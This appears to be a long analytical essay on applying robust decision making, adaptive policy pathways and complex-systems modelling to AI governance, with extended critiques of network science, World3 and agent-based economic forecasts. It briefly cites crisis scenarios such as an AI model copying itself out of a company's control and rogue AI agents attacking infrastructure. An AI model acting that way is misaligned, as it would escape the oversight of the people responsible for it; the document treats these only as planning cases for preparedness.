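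Haasnoot and colleagues turned the idea of a policy that changes on a signal into a planning method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners work out under what conditions each measure would stop meeting its goal and which measures could replace it. They draw the possible sequences as something like a metro map, on which some routes stay open for a long time and others end early. Then they choose a first step, decide what to monitor, and agree on the reading that will trigger the next step.

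Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a storm barrier takes ten years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the town has to order the barrier when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. The planners don't need to forecast whether that will happen in 2050 or 2090, but they do need to know how fast the sea could rise during construction. At two centimetres a year, a 40-centimetre trigger would leave the town exposed for five years, so the trigger would have to be 30 centimetres.

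Rapid growth makes this harder. Suppose a new limit on AI takes a year to put into force, and a measured ability becomes dangerous at a level of 100. If the ability doubles once a year, the government has to act at 50. If it doubles every four months, the government has to act at 12.5, when most people may see no reason for a limit. The method works without a forecast only if the trigger allows for the fastest growth that planners consider possible, which will produce more false alarms.

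A dike planner can also read the sea level off a gauge, but some of the triggers proposed for AI are harder to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers, such as the ability to complete several-week software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The software test is fairly easy to run. The share of research that AI has automated depends on how people count it, and governments would have to get most of the data from the companies they might restrict. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, notes that when everyone has a reason to keep information secret for as long as possible, a sign may become visible only when it is already time to act.

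AI companies have adopted their own triggers. Mengesha's examples are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All of them call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability. But each company decides for itself and treats each type of hazard separately. Mengesha finds no clear response in these policies to a model that has copied itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for a common set of scenarios, so that an authority could find gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

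Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes promise to adapt later so they can leave a hard choice to time or to somebody else. A trigger agreed in advance makes this harder, but only if people can tell whether the trigger has been reached and someone has the power to act on it.

### From water planning to AI policy

Robust decision making is well established in planning for physical infrastructure. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) names water resources, energy and coastal resilience as areas where it helps decision-makers, and the Netherlands manages flood risk with a similar approach of monitoring and adapting. These methods suit water planning well. A water agency may not know how much rain will fall in forty years, but it has long records of past flows, understands how a reservoir fills and empties, and controls much of the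 system it is planning for. Its simulated futures can therefore differ mainly in quantities such as rainfall and demand. An AI regulator would also have to vary the model's basic rules, such as how developers respond to a rival's progress, and would have much less data for checking those rules.

Few people have applied this kind of planning to AI policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) said that governments and researchers had yet to apply it seriously to AI. The LessWrong proposal to test AI policy organisations' plans against tens of thousands of generated futures likewise said that its author knew of nobody doing so.

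Mengesha and colleagues ran their own pilot. They started with capabilities a government might need in a crisis, such as containing an AI system already in use, and asked in which scenarios each would help. The scenarios covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. Within each class, they varied three yes-or-no features, including whether the harm was intended, giving eight combinations. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves.

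They then ranked the capabilities under five different rules. One favoured capabilities that would help without serious side effects, while another was based only on the worst scenarios. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a system in use.

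If this result held up, governments could begin some preparations before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the ranking. Researchers judged whether a capability would help in a scenario, without simulating what would happen if a government used it.

Other recent work uses parts of the method. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy (2026)* varies the uncertain numbers in an economic model to see which conclusions still hold. It recommends relying on the ranking of policies and reporting the numbers only as ranges. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions (2026)* uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of written scenarios. This makes variety easy to get, but a language model's evaluation of a scenario is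 weaker evidence than a calculation whose assumptions a critic can change one at a time.

RAND itself has approached AI with other tools. In one exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials meeting to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, which a simulation might miss, but it can't show whether the same response would work against a different attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closer to the aim of robust decision making. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible.

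### The analyst still chooses the futures

A policy is robust only across the futures that analysts thought to include. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 planning scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. An analyst could similarly skew results towards strict limits on AI by adding many dangerous futures, or against them by adding many safe ones.

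The minimax regret rule depends only on each policy's largest regret, so ten more dangerous futures with the same payoffs would not affect the result. But a single new kind of future can change which policy is chosen. If the government adds a future in which AI is dangerous and no warning comes, the tightening limit has a maximum regret of 22 and the rule selects the fixed limit, however unlikely that future is.

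Lempert and colleagues accept that the choice of futures matters, but they consider a narrow set more dangerous than one that includes some implausible futures. Analysts can discard an absurd future, such as the one in which leaders didn't care about health, but they can't examine one they left out. Computer searches help because they can expose failures that the policy's supporters would rather not find. Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding which features will vary between scenarios before writing any, so that critics can at least see what the analysts chose.

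These replies work best when the uncertainty is about numbers. A search can try every combination of growth rate and cost, but it can't find a mechanism that nobody put into the model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* calls this its deepest limitation. Its equations use numbers from the economy before automation, but AI may change what a firm is and what workers do. Analysts can reduce the problem by using several models with different rules. The problem would get worse if every organisation adopted the same model, because all their plans might then fail together, as the LessWrong proposal notes.

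### What maximum regret leaves out

Maximum regret does not depend on probability. In the table, having no limit has a regret of 22 because of the dangerous future, whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a million. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. They add that when a group uses the rule, the result does not reflect how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take a particular future.

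The ranking can also change when someone adds a policy that nobody would choose. Suppose the government considers an emergency defence programme that has payoffs of −5, −5 and 8. Its maximum regret is 15, so it doesn't rank first. But it raises the best payoff in the dangerous future from 2 to 8, which raises the maximum regret of the tightening limit to 8. The fixed limit's maximum regret stays at 6, so it now ranks first, although neither limit has changed. People who want a particular result can therefore influence it by choosing which policies to list, as well as which futures.

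Lempert and colleagues reply that they look at a policy's regret across all the futures rather than applying the rule mechanically. They bring in probabilities near the end, when only a few important uncertainties remain, and ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision.

If the slow future and the fast, safe one in the table are equally likely, and the dangerous future has probability p, the average payoffs are 9 − 29p with no limit, 4.5 − 2.5p with the fixed limit and 7 − 7p with the tightening limit. The tightening limit has the highest average if p is between about 9 and 56 per cent. A person who puts the danger at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 50 can therefore support the same policy. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent would still want no limit, and the analysis gives that person no reason to change their mind. But it does narrow a general argument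 about the future to whether the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent.

Some decision-makers don't want a robust policy. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for great wealth, and leaders who want to overturn the established order. Such people may care most about the few futures in which they could win a huge prize. A company or state that hopes to win an AI race may think the same way. If so, seeing a table of regrets would not lead it to slow down.

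The table also has only one decision-maker. Real governments and companies react to one another's policies, so a plan to adapt may change what the others do. Lempert and colleagues point out that inflexibility sometimes forces others to concede, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. If a government announces that it will relax its limit once the cost passes 1 per cent of output, a rival that can raise the cost has a reason to do so.

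## The case that systems thinking adds little

A planner can fill in a regret table using ordinary economics or expert judgement, without any theory of complex adaptive systems. Sceptics suspect that most advice given in the name of complexity doesn't need the theory either. They argue that the approach is too vague to be proved wrong, that the general laws its proponents promised have turned out weak, and that AI risk depends on so few decision-makers that the approach is unnecessary.

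### Too vague to be wrong

Much of the criticism in *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995), an article in *Scientific American*, came from people with ties to the Santa Fe Institute. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on the institute's board, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers noticed that a simulation resembled something in biology or physics and concluded at once that they had a decent model of it. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited the institute twice, called artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computer programs, "basically a fact-free science". The physicist Seth Lloyd had counted at least 31 definitions of complexity.

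Horgan thought the whole field rested on a bad inference. Simple rules can produce complicated patterns on a computer, but it does not follow that simple rules produce the complicated patterns in the world. The agency whose inspector numbers fitted two different hiring rules is a small example of the problem.

Vagueness can also protect a claim from contrary evidence. Christopher Langton and Norman Packard concluded from experiments with cellular automata that a system's capacity to process information peaks at "the edge of chaos", between rigid order and randomness. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied the same kind of system, and their results did not support this conclusion. According to Mitchell, defenders of the idea responded by repeatedly changing its definition.

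The same complaint has come up in discussions of AI risk. When Futerman urged people who study existential risk to think in terms of complex systems, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that this could be an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval because nobody would defend the opposite. The commenter asked for a model from complexity science that explains something otherwise unexplained or outperforms another model on a feature that matters.

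Sceptics can add that some people who start from the unpredictability of complex systems recommend early regulation, while others recommend restraint. The blog Do the Math, which is sympathetic to systems thinking, concludes instead that a true systems thinker recognises the limits of human understanding and does not offer solutions. Since the same premise can lead to all three positions, it gives a government little help in choosing between them.

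The ideas may also be less new than they sound. In a 2012 review, the political scientist Paul Cairney asked what complexity theory adds to the study of public policy. Political scientists already used the idea of path dependence, and the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policies stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly. Cairney was interested in complexity theory and did not dismiss it. Still, new vocabulary for known patterns would not by itself help anyone make better policy.

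Defenders can accept most of these criticisms of systems thinking as a general outlook and still deny that they apply to the models. A programmer has to specify every rule in a simulation, so other people can find out that a rule is wrong, as Ehrentreich did with the artificial stock market. Crutchfield and Mitchell, who were Santa Fe researchers, tested one of the institute's best-known ideas and found problems with it. The contradictory policy advice comes largely from different assumptions about how fast harm grows and what people learn by waiting. Modellers can find out which of those assumptions matters most.

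Horgan also relied on a 1994 paper in *Science* by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because knowledge of such systems is always partial. They were writing about proving that a model is true. Weather models fail that standard too, yet people sensibly use them because they predict better than the alternatives. But this defence of models does not support recommending "a systems approach" without offering a model.

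### The dispute over scale-free networks

Holland hoped for general principles that would hold across economies, immune systems and computer networks. Several of the people Horgan interviewed doubted that this hope would be met. Simon predicted "a bust on the notion of unification", and Mitchell, a former student of Holland's, said she did not even know what a unified theory would mean.

The physicist Per Bak proposed what was then a leading candidate for a general theory of complex systems. He noted that small earthquakes, market swings and extinctions are common and large ones rare, in proportions that follow a power law, and he compared them all to avalanches on a sandpile. Sidney Nagel and others in Chicago studied real sand and found that their pile alternated between stillness and large avalanches. Bak answered that other experiments had confirmed his model. But even a perfect fit would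 not show a common cause, since, as Horgan pointed out, a bell curve can describe both intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies.

Networks seemed to offer a better law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that links in three very different networks followed a power law, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 3, nodes with 20 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 2,000 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 1,000. Researchers call such networks scale-free because the ratio is the same at every scale. Barabási and Albert explained this by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Scientific papers gain citations like this, since a much-cited paper is easier to find.

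The law mattered because highly connected nodes, or hubs, help things spread. In a standard approximation, an infection can persist if its transmission rate along each link, divided by the recovery rate, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the average number of links per node divided by the average squared number of links. If 1,000 people have four contacts each, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 990 of them have three contacts and ten have 103, the average is still four, but the average square is 115 and the threshold falls to about 0.035.

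In an infinitely large scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the average squared number of connections per node is infinite and the threshold is zero, so even a barely contagious infection can persist. If the networks that connect banks, power stations or AI products were all of this type, policymakers would know a good deal about cascades before mapping any of these networks.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recalls that researchers used to plot their data on logarithmic axes and claim a power law if the points looked straight enough. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied stricter tests to 928 network data sets. They split the many data sets that had more than one count of links, such as incoming and outgoing, into simple graphs. For each graph, they fitted a power law to the best-connected nodes, tested whether the fit was plausible,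 and compared it with four other curves.

| Evidence for a power law | What the data set had to show | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | No other curve is clearly better in at least half its graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | A power law is plausible in at least half its graphs | 29% |
| Weak | The same, with at least 50 nodes in the power-law region | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and super-weak evidence, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half its graphs | 10% |
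| Strongest | Strong evidence in almost all its graphs | 4% |
| None | Neither super-weak nor weakest evidence | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. In 88 per cent of the data sets, a log-normal curve fitted at least as well as a power law. A log-normal curve can also have a long tail of well-connected nodes, but it lacks a power law's constant ratio. No social network reached the "strong" category, whereas 28 per cent of technological networks did. Fungal networks made up 28 per cent of the collection and none qualified for any category, but leaving them out raises the share in the top category only from 4 to 5 per cent.

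Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* reports that when the preprint appeared in 2018, most network scientists accepted its statistics but interpreted the results to fit what they already believed. Barabási did not accept the statistics. His *Love is All You Need* (2018) called the search "fruitless" and said the work failed on conceptual and technical grounds.

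Van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, made the technical case in detail. They first objected to classifying a whole network by the share of its graphs that pass. If every network had two layers and only one passed, requiring "at least half" to pass would make all networks scale-free, while requiring "more than half" would make none scale-free. When Broido and Clauset required only one qualifying graph per data set, the share in the top category rose from 4 to 18 per cent.

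Van der Hoorn and colleagues also objected that the test looks for a pure power law, which even the original preferential-attachment model does not produce. In that model the share of nodes with k links is 4/(k(k+1)(k+2)). A pure power law would give the same ratio each time the number of links doubles, but in this model nodes with two links are a quarter as common as nodes with one, nodes with 20 are a seventh as common as nodes with 10, and the ratio approaches one eighth only among the best-connected nodes. Broido and Clauset's method reduces this problem by ignoring poorly connected nodes, but it needs a lot of data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues grew artificial networks by preferential attachment and found that the test usually wrongly rejected a power law in networks with fewer than about 10,000 nodes. By their reading, about 70 per cent of Broido and Clauset's networks were smaller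 than that.

The 4 per cent figure therefore probably underestimates the share of networks that are approximately scale-free, by an amount that depends on the definition. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) allowed any departure from a power law that fades in importance as the number of links grows. They studied 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, and 49 per cent of the undirected ones qualified. But they acknowledged that their cut-off was arbitrary and that no test on finite data can decide whether a network belongs to this broader class. The broader definition makes the claim more realistic but also very hard to refute, an objection critics also raised to the edge of chaos.

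Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested about 200 networks. They drew random samples of a quarter, a half and three quarters of each network's nodes and checked whether the link counts followed the same curve at every size, after allowing for the limit that size puts on the largest hubs. Many networks passed, including protein interactions and web links, but transport, infrastructure and social networks often failed.

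Small details of method can still change what a network model implies. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, reanalysed 3,440 lists of link counts from Broido and Clauset's collection. A common fitting method may include only some of the nodes whose link count equals its cut-off. In 9.9 per cent of the fits, how many of these nodes it included could determine whether the estimated exponent implied a finite or an infinite average squared link count, and so whether an epidemic threshold would exist in a very large network.

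Barabási's conceptual reply is that preferential attachment explains a mechanism and was never meant as a model of the internet or the cell. He notes that exponents in real networks range from 2 to 8, which growth and preferential attachment alone cannot explain. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes a similar defence, in which researchers add features to the basic model for each case. For instance, the basic model predicts that the oldest websites have the most links, but real hubs are not always the oldest sites.

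This is a reasonable way to do science, but it gives up much of what made the law attractive to policymakers. In a network with an exponent of 8, hubs are so rare that the epidemic threshold does not vanish, so policymakers can no longer infer from the label "scale-free" how easily trouble will spread. The lesson about hubs is safer. Holme endorses the view that whether a network has a heavy tail, meaning a relatively large number of highly connected nodes, matters far more than whether the tail follows a power law. In the example of 1,000 people, ten hubs cut the threshold to about a seventh, although the network does not follow a power law. Applying this lesson still requires mapping the particular network and finding its hubs.

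### A contest between a few players

Even a successful science of large systems might be the wrong tool for AI. If the United States, China and a few firms decide how the most powerful AI systems develop, bargaining theory may explain most of what matters.

Suppose that a lead in AI is worth 100, that two states have equal chances of winning it, and that each would lose 20 to spending and accidents if they raced. Racing is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each state, and both would do better under any agreement that gives each more than 30 of the 100. If they race anyway, bargaining theory suggests two possible reasons. They may be too optimistic. If each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from racing, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Or they may agree about the odds but not trust each other to keep a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon explained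 wars in a similar way in 1995. The remedies are to share information about capabilities and to verify compliance, and analysts can identify both without simulating thousands of agents.

Systems thinkers can reply that this analysis takes the players and payoffs as given. Investors, chip suppliers, voters and customers all influence how much a player would gain from a lead or lose by pausing. The number of players can also change. If each party has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent with two parties and about 36 per cent with twenty. A two-player theory will explain less as more developers become able to copy advanced AI.

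Bargaining theory is still the better starting point for understanding a treaty between two governments. It is less useful for understanding gradual disempowerment, which an agreement between two leaders would not automatically stop.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a different reason for setting complexity aside. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. If so, how it would interact with markets or culture hardly matters. They call for an international ban on building one.

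Their argument simplifies the goal but not the coordination needed to reach it. Governments would have to keep a ban in force while computing got cheaper and secret projects got easier, and some would suspect others of cheating. Models of how evasion spreads could help, but so could the history of arms control. People who reject the premise, because they expect to control such systems or expect the harm to come slowly, still need to understand how the rest of society would react.

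### Long chains of causes

Arguments about systemic risk often run through many steps. *Systemic Cascading Risks*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, describes a common objection to them, which is that any step may fail, so each extra step makes the conclusion less likely. If five independent steps each have a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five hold about 17 per cent of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly preferred narrow interventions to broad ones, partly because the narrow ones depend on fewer causal steps.

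The essay replies that society is a network, in which a shock can travel by many routes. If ten independent chains of that kind all lead to the same harm, the probability that at least one holds is about 84 per cent. But routes through a real society are rarely independent. If the ten chains share three of their five links, the probability is only about 34 per cent.

A harm that can come about in many ways is also harder to prevent. Blocking one of the ten independent chains lowers the risk only from 84 to 81 per cent, which supports Ord's caution about broad problems. But if the chains share a link, halving the chance that this link holds halves the total risk. The essay therefore recommends protecting supplies of food, water and energy, because the effects of many shocks depend on them.

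The essay's evidence consists largely of cascades that have already happened. Rising food prices contributed to the crisis in which protesters drove out Sri Lanka's president in 2022. Egypt had bought about 85 per cent of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine, and its wheat prices jumped by 44 per cent when the war began, yet its president stayed in power. Both countries suffered a shock, so a list of cascades does not explain why only one government fell. The essay also suggests that a few further cascades could carry political instability into the regulation of dangerous technologies, but the objectors want to know how probable those cascades are.

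### What would persuade a sceptic

The commenter who warned of an applause light set a fair test, because a complexity model could pass it. The model should be compared with the simplest method people would otherwise use, such as a trend line or a two-player bargaining model. The modellers should publish their predictions before the outcome is known, since almost any theory can explain Sri Lanka afterwards. Crutchfield told Horgan that a useful theory needs "not only statistics but also mechanisms". By that standard, the model should also get the steps leading to the outcome right.

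For AI, a researcher could map which products depend on which foundation models and predict which services will fail, and in what order, when one of those models goes down. The rival forecast might assume that the services with the most users will suffer most. A second test could compare two sets of predictions about which AI companies will weaken their safety commitments after a competitor's release, one from a simulation that includes investors, suppliers and staff, and the other from a two-player model.

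If the more complex model repeatedly forecast better than the simpler one, critics could no longer call it vague. A sceptic could still ask whether the extra accuracy would change anyone's decision. A map of dependencies would meet that test if it led a regulator to require a backup for a little-known service that the simpler forecast had ranked near the bottom, and the backup then kept other services running during an outage.

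## How well complex-systems models have predicted

Whether a complexity model can pass the sceptics' test of beating a simpler method depends on what it has to forecast. In the bar problem, a forecaster could predict an event, such as more than 60 people coming next Thursday, or a distribution, such as attendance averaging 60 and how often it will exceed 70. The bar's owner may want only a ranking of policies, such as whether a cover charge or a second room would reduce crowding more. Arthur's model is suited to predicting the distribution of attendance but not the turnout on a particular night.

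### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported on a system dynamics model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The model, World3, divides the world into population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest. Limited land, limited resources and pollution work against growth, but often after long delays, so the world economy can overshoot its limits.

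*The Limits to Growth* presented 12 scenarios for the years 1900 to 2100. In the best-known scenario, called the standard run or "business as usual", resources become scarce, industrial output and food production fall, and then population falls. A second version assumed twice the resources and ended in collapse from pollution instead. The researchers stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. But according to Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), they also concluded that if the world kept pursuing economic growth, output and then population would decline within this century. This conditional forecast can be tested. Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) corrects the common belief that the book predicted collapse by 2000.

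In a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", the economist William Nordhaus attacked World3's simpler predecessor, which the engineer Jay Forrester had described in *World Dynamics*. He complained that Forrester had not checked the model's relationships against data, and that modest changes to its assumptions about technology and substitution could radically change its results. Other economists said that World3 neglected prices, which lead people to use less of a resource when it becomes scarce, as in Hayek's example of tin.

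Turner later compared World3 with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best, and reached the same conclusion after 40 years. Herrington compared four scenarios with more recent data and found the closest match with two scenarios other than the standard run. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a sharp decline, while the other assumes very rapid technological progress and has a milder decline. Several variables hardly differ between these scenarios before 2020, so the data could not show which of them the world was following.

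In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the 2005 version of World3, repeatedly adjusting 35 of its parameters to bring its output closer to eight data series, most of them covering 50 years. Their overall error measure fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 for the business-as-usual scenario to 0.272. The fit improved for industrial output and pollution but worsened for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled. The refitted model still produces a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion.

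This is weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because Nebel and colleagues scored the model on the data they had used to fit it. Some of the new values are also odd. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1, and the delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, note that the available data do not allow an easy assessment of non-renewable resources or persistent pollution, two of the most important quantities. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption and atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration as substitutes.

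None of these comparisons included a simple baseline forecast. For population, a straight line can serve as one. The world had about 3.85 billion people in 1972 and was adding about 75 million a year. Continuing at that rate gives 7.6 billion in 2022, about 5 per cent below the true figure of 8 billion. The business-as-usual scenario in the 2005 version of World3 did somewhat better, with a typical error of about 2 per cent, but its builders had three more decades of data. A good match for population reveals little about collapse, since population rises throughout these 50 years in both the straight line and World3.

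The period in which data can show whether World3 predicts better than a trend line has only just begun. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), welfare stops rising in the business-as-usual run at around 2020 and collapse begins at around 2030. Nebel and colleagues point out that the United Nations' Human Development Index began to fall in 2019, but the pandemic is a more likely cause than resource depletion, and the index had recovered by 2023. If industrial output is still growing in the mid-2030s, both the standard run and the refitted model will have been wrong. Defenders could then switch to a scenario with more resources and a later peak, so it matters that they say beforehand which scenario they expect.

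### Forecasting a national economy

Agent-based modellers have faced a harder test because economists already had standard forecasting methods. The physicist and economist J. Doyne Farmer argued in *Economics needs to treat the economy as a complex system* (2012) that a good model begins and ends with data. An early simulation, built by the economist Barbara Bergmann in 1974, nearly met that standard. It could fit American economic statistics from 1967 to 1970, according to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024). But fitting past figures is easier than forecasting new ones, and most later models only tried to reproduce general patterns such as booms and slumps.

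In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated the whole Austrian economy, with millions of people and firms in 64 industries. They set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, and ran it up to three years ahead each time. Each forecast was the average of 500 runs.

They compared it with four other models. The simplest, an autoregressive (AR) model, forecasts each variable from its own latest value. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the latest values of several variables together. A vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships to which the variables tend to return. The fourth was an equilibrium model of the type central banks use, in which households and firms plan rationally for the future. The table converts the results into typical percentage errors in the level of GDP.

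| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Equilibrium model | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

In forecasts three years ahead, the agent-based model had about half the error of the VAR but slightly more than the AR model, which needs only one series of past figures. The VECM had the smallest error at every horizon. Chance could explain all the differences in GDP error between the agent-based model and the VAR or AR model, partly because the ten-year test period contained 39 starting quarters but only about three separate three-year periods.

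The tie with the AR model may have arisen because the simulated people and firms use AR rules to form their expectations of growth and inflation. The tie with the equilibrium model is also less impressive than it sounds, because that model is based on an American one that *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) tested and found "quite bad" at predicting output, consumption, investment and wages. The American model's predictions responded late to the 2009 recession and underestimated it.

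Poledna and colleagues also gave the models the actual future figures for exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error fell from 3.0 to about 1.3 per cent, and the AR model's from 2.9 to 1.4. Knowing these external figures therefore helped far more than simulating households and firms in detail.

The simulation does have an advantage in detail, because it forecasts every industry, but the accuracy of these forecasts varies. Its three-year error was about 10 per cent smaller than a VAR's for construction, but nearly four times as large for real estate, where the official figures depend on how statisticians estimate rents. Poledna and colleagues also used revised data, some of which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The model relies on tables of trade between industries, which Austria publishes four to five years late.

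Their approach did not work as well in other countries at first. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, used it to forecast 38 countries' economies, starting from 20 different quarters between 2013 and 2017. Its GDP errors were 3 to 12 per cent larger than those of an autoregressive (AR) model. They then built a version with a housing market and more realistic households, and fitted seven parameters to data from before the test period. The new version's GDP errors were 38 to 63 per cent smaller than the AR model's.

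This is the best result so far for agent-based forecasting, but it needs some caution because of how Wiese and colleagues measured error. Poledna and colleagues averaged their runs before scoring them, whereas Wiese and colleagues scored individual runs and took the median. Scoring individual runs penalises variation between runs as well as bias. Suppose one model's runs scatter evenly around the true figure and typically miss it by 1 point, while another's all miss by half a point in the same direction. The second model scores better, although the first model's average is exactly right. Part of the improvement could therefore come from less noisy runs. Repeating the test with averaged forecasts would show how much.

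Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, took the opposite approach and used a very small model, with about 2,000 agents. It draws nearly all its information about a country from one table of trade between industries. Its forecasts of Austrian growth one year ahead had an average error of 1.22 percentage points over nine years. In the five years Jaraiz classes as free of crisis, the average error was 0.42 points, close to the 0.48 of Austria's best professional forecaster. But this implies an average error of about 2.2 points in the other four years, and a forecaster does not know in advance whether a year will be free of crisis. The model also overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year, which is more than Germany's actual growth.

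Jaraiz discards runs in which the simulated economy collapses, up to 8 per cent of them. That may be sensible when a collapse is a fault in the program, but it also prevents the model from predicting a real one. Hommes and Poledna (2026) report in *Forecasting economic crises* that their model of the euro area forecasts better than standard models and predicts the start of the Great Recession of 2008 without any outside shock. If the result holds up, it would be an important success, because simple methods are weakest at turning points. However, the modellers knew about the recession when they built the model, and it is a single event. A record of published warnings, including false alarms, would be more convincing.

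### Early warnings of tipping points

Another approach is to look for signs that a system is close to a tipping point, without modelling it in detail. It relies on the observation that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a threshold. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in *Nature* in 2009.

Suppose that births in a lake's fish population balance deaths and catches. After a hard winter, the surviving fish have more food and breed faster, so the population recovers. If people catch more fish every year, fewer of these extra births go towards recovery. Close to the tipping point, births after a hard winter barely exceed deaths and catches, so the population takes years to return to normal. Past that point, deaths and catches exceed births and the population collapses.

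Suppose a new random shock of typical size arrives every month, and a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains one month later. The variance of the population, which measures how widely it fluctuates, is then the variance of a single shock divided by 1 − *a*².

| Share remaining after a month (a) | Months until 90% of a disturbance has gone | Variance, as a multiple of one shock's |
|---|---|---|
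| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

An observer who doesn't know where the threshold is could therefore watch for larger fluctuations and for rising autocorrelation, meaning that each month's figure becomes more like the last.

Both signals can mislead. Fluctuations also grow if the weather becomes more variable, even when no threshold is near. A single large shock can push a system past a threshold without any slowing beforehand. The record also has to be long, because a few years of data give little information about the speed of recovery when a disturbance takes 229 months to fade.

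The first historical evidence for the warning signals came in 2008, when Vasilis Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues reported that climate fluctuations had slowed before each of eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. But they had chosen cases in which a shift was known to have happened, and Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that this can mislead. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold, picked out those that had collapsed by chance, and found that these often showed the signals too.

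Sarah Burthe and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by testing 126 long records of marine and freshwater life, whether or not anything dramatic had happened. They counted how often abrupt changes in abundance and warning signals occurred together.

| Signal | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

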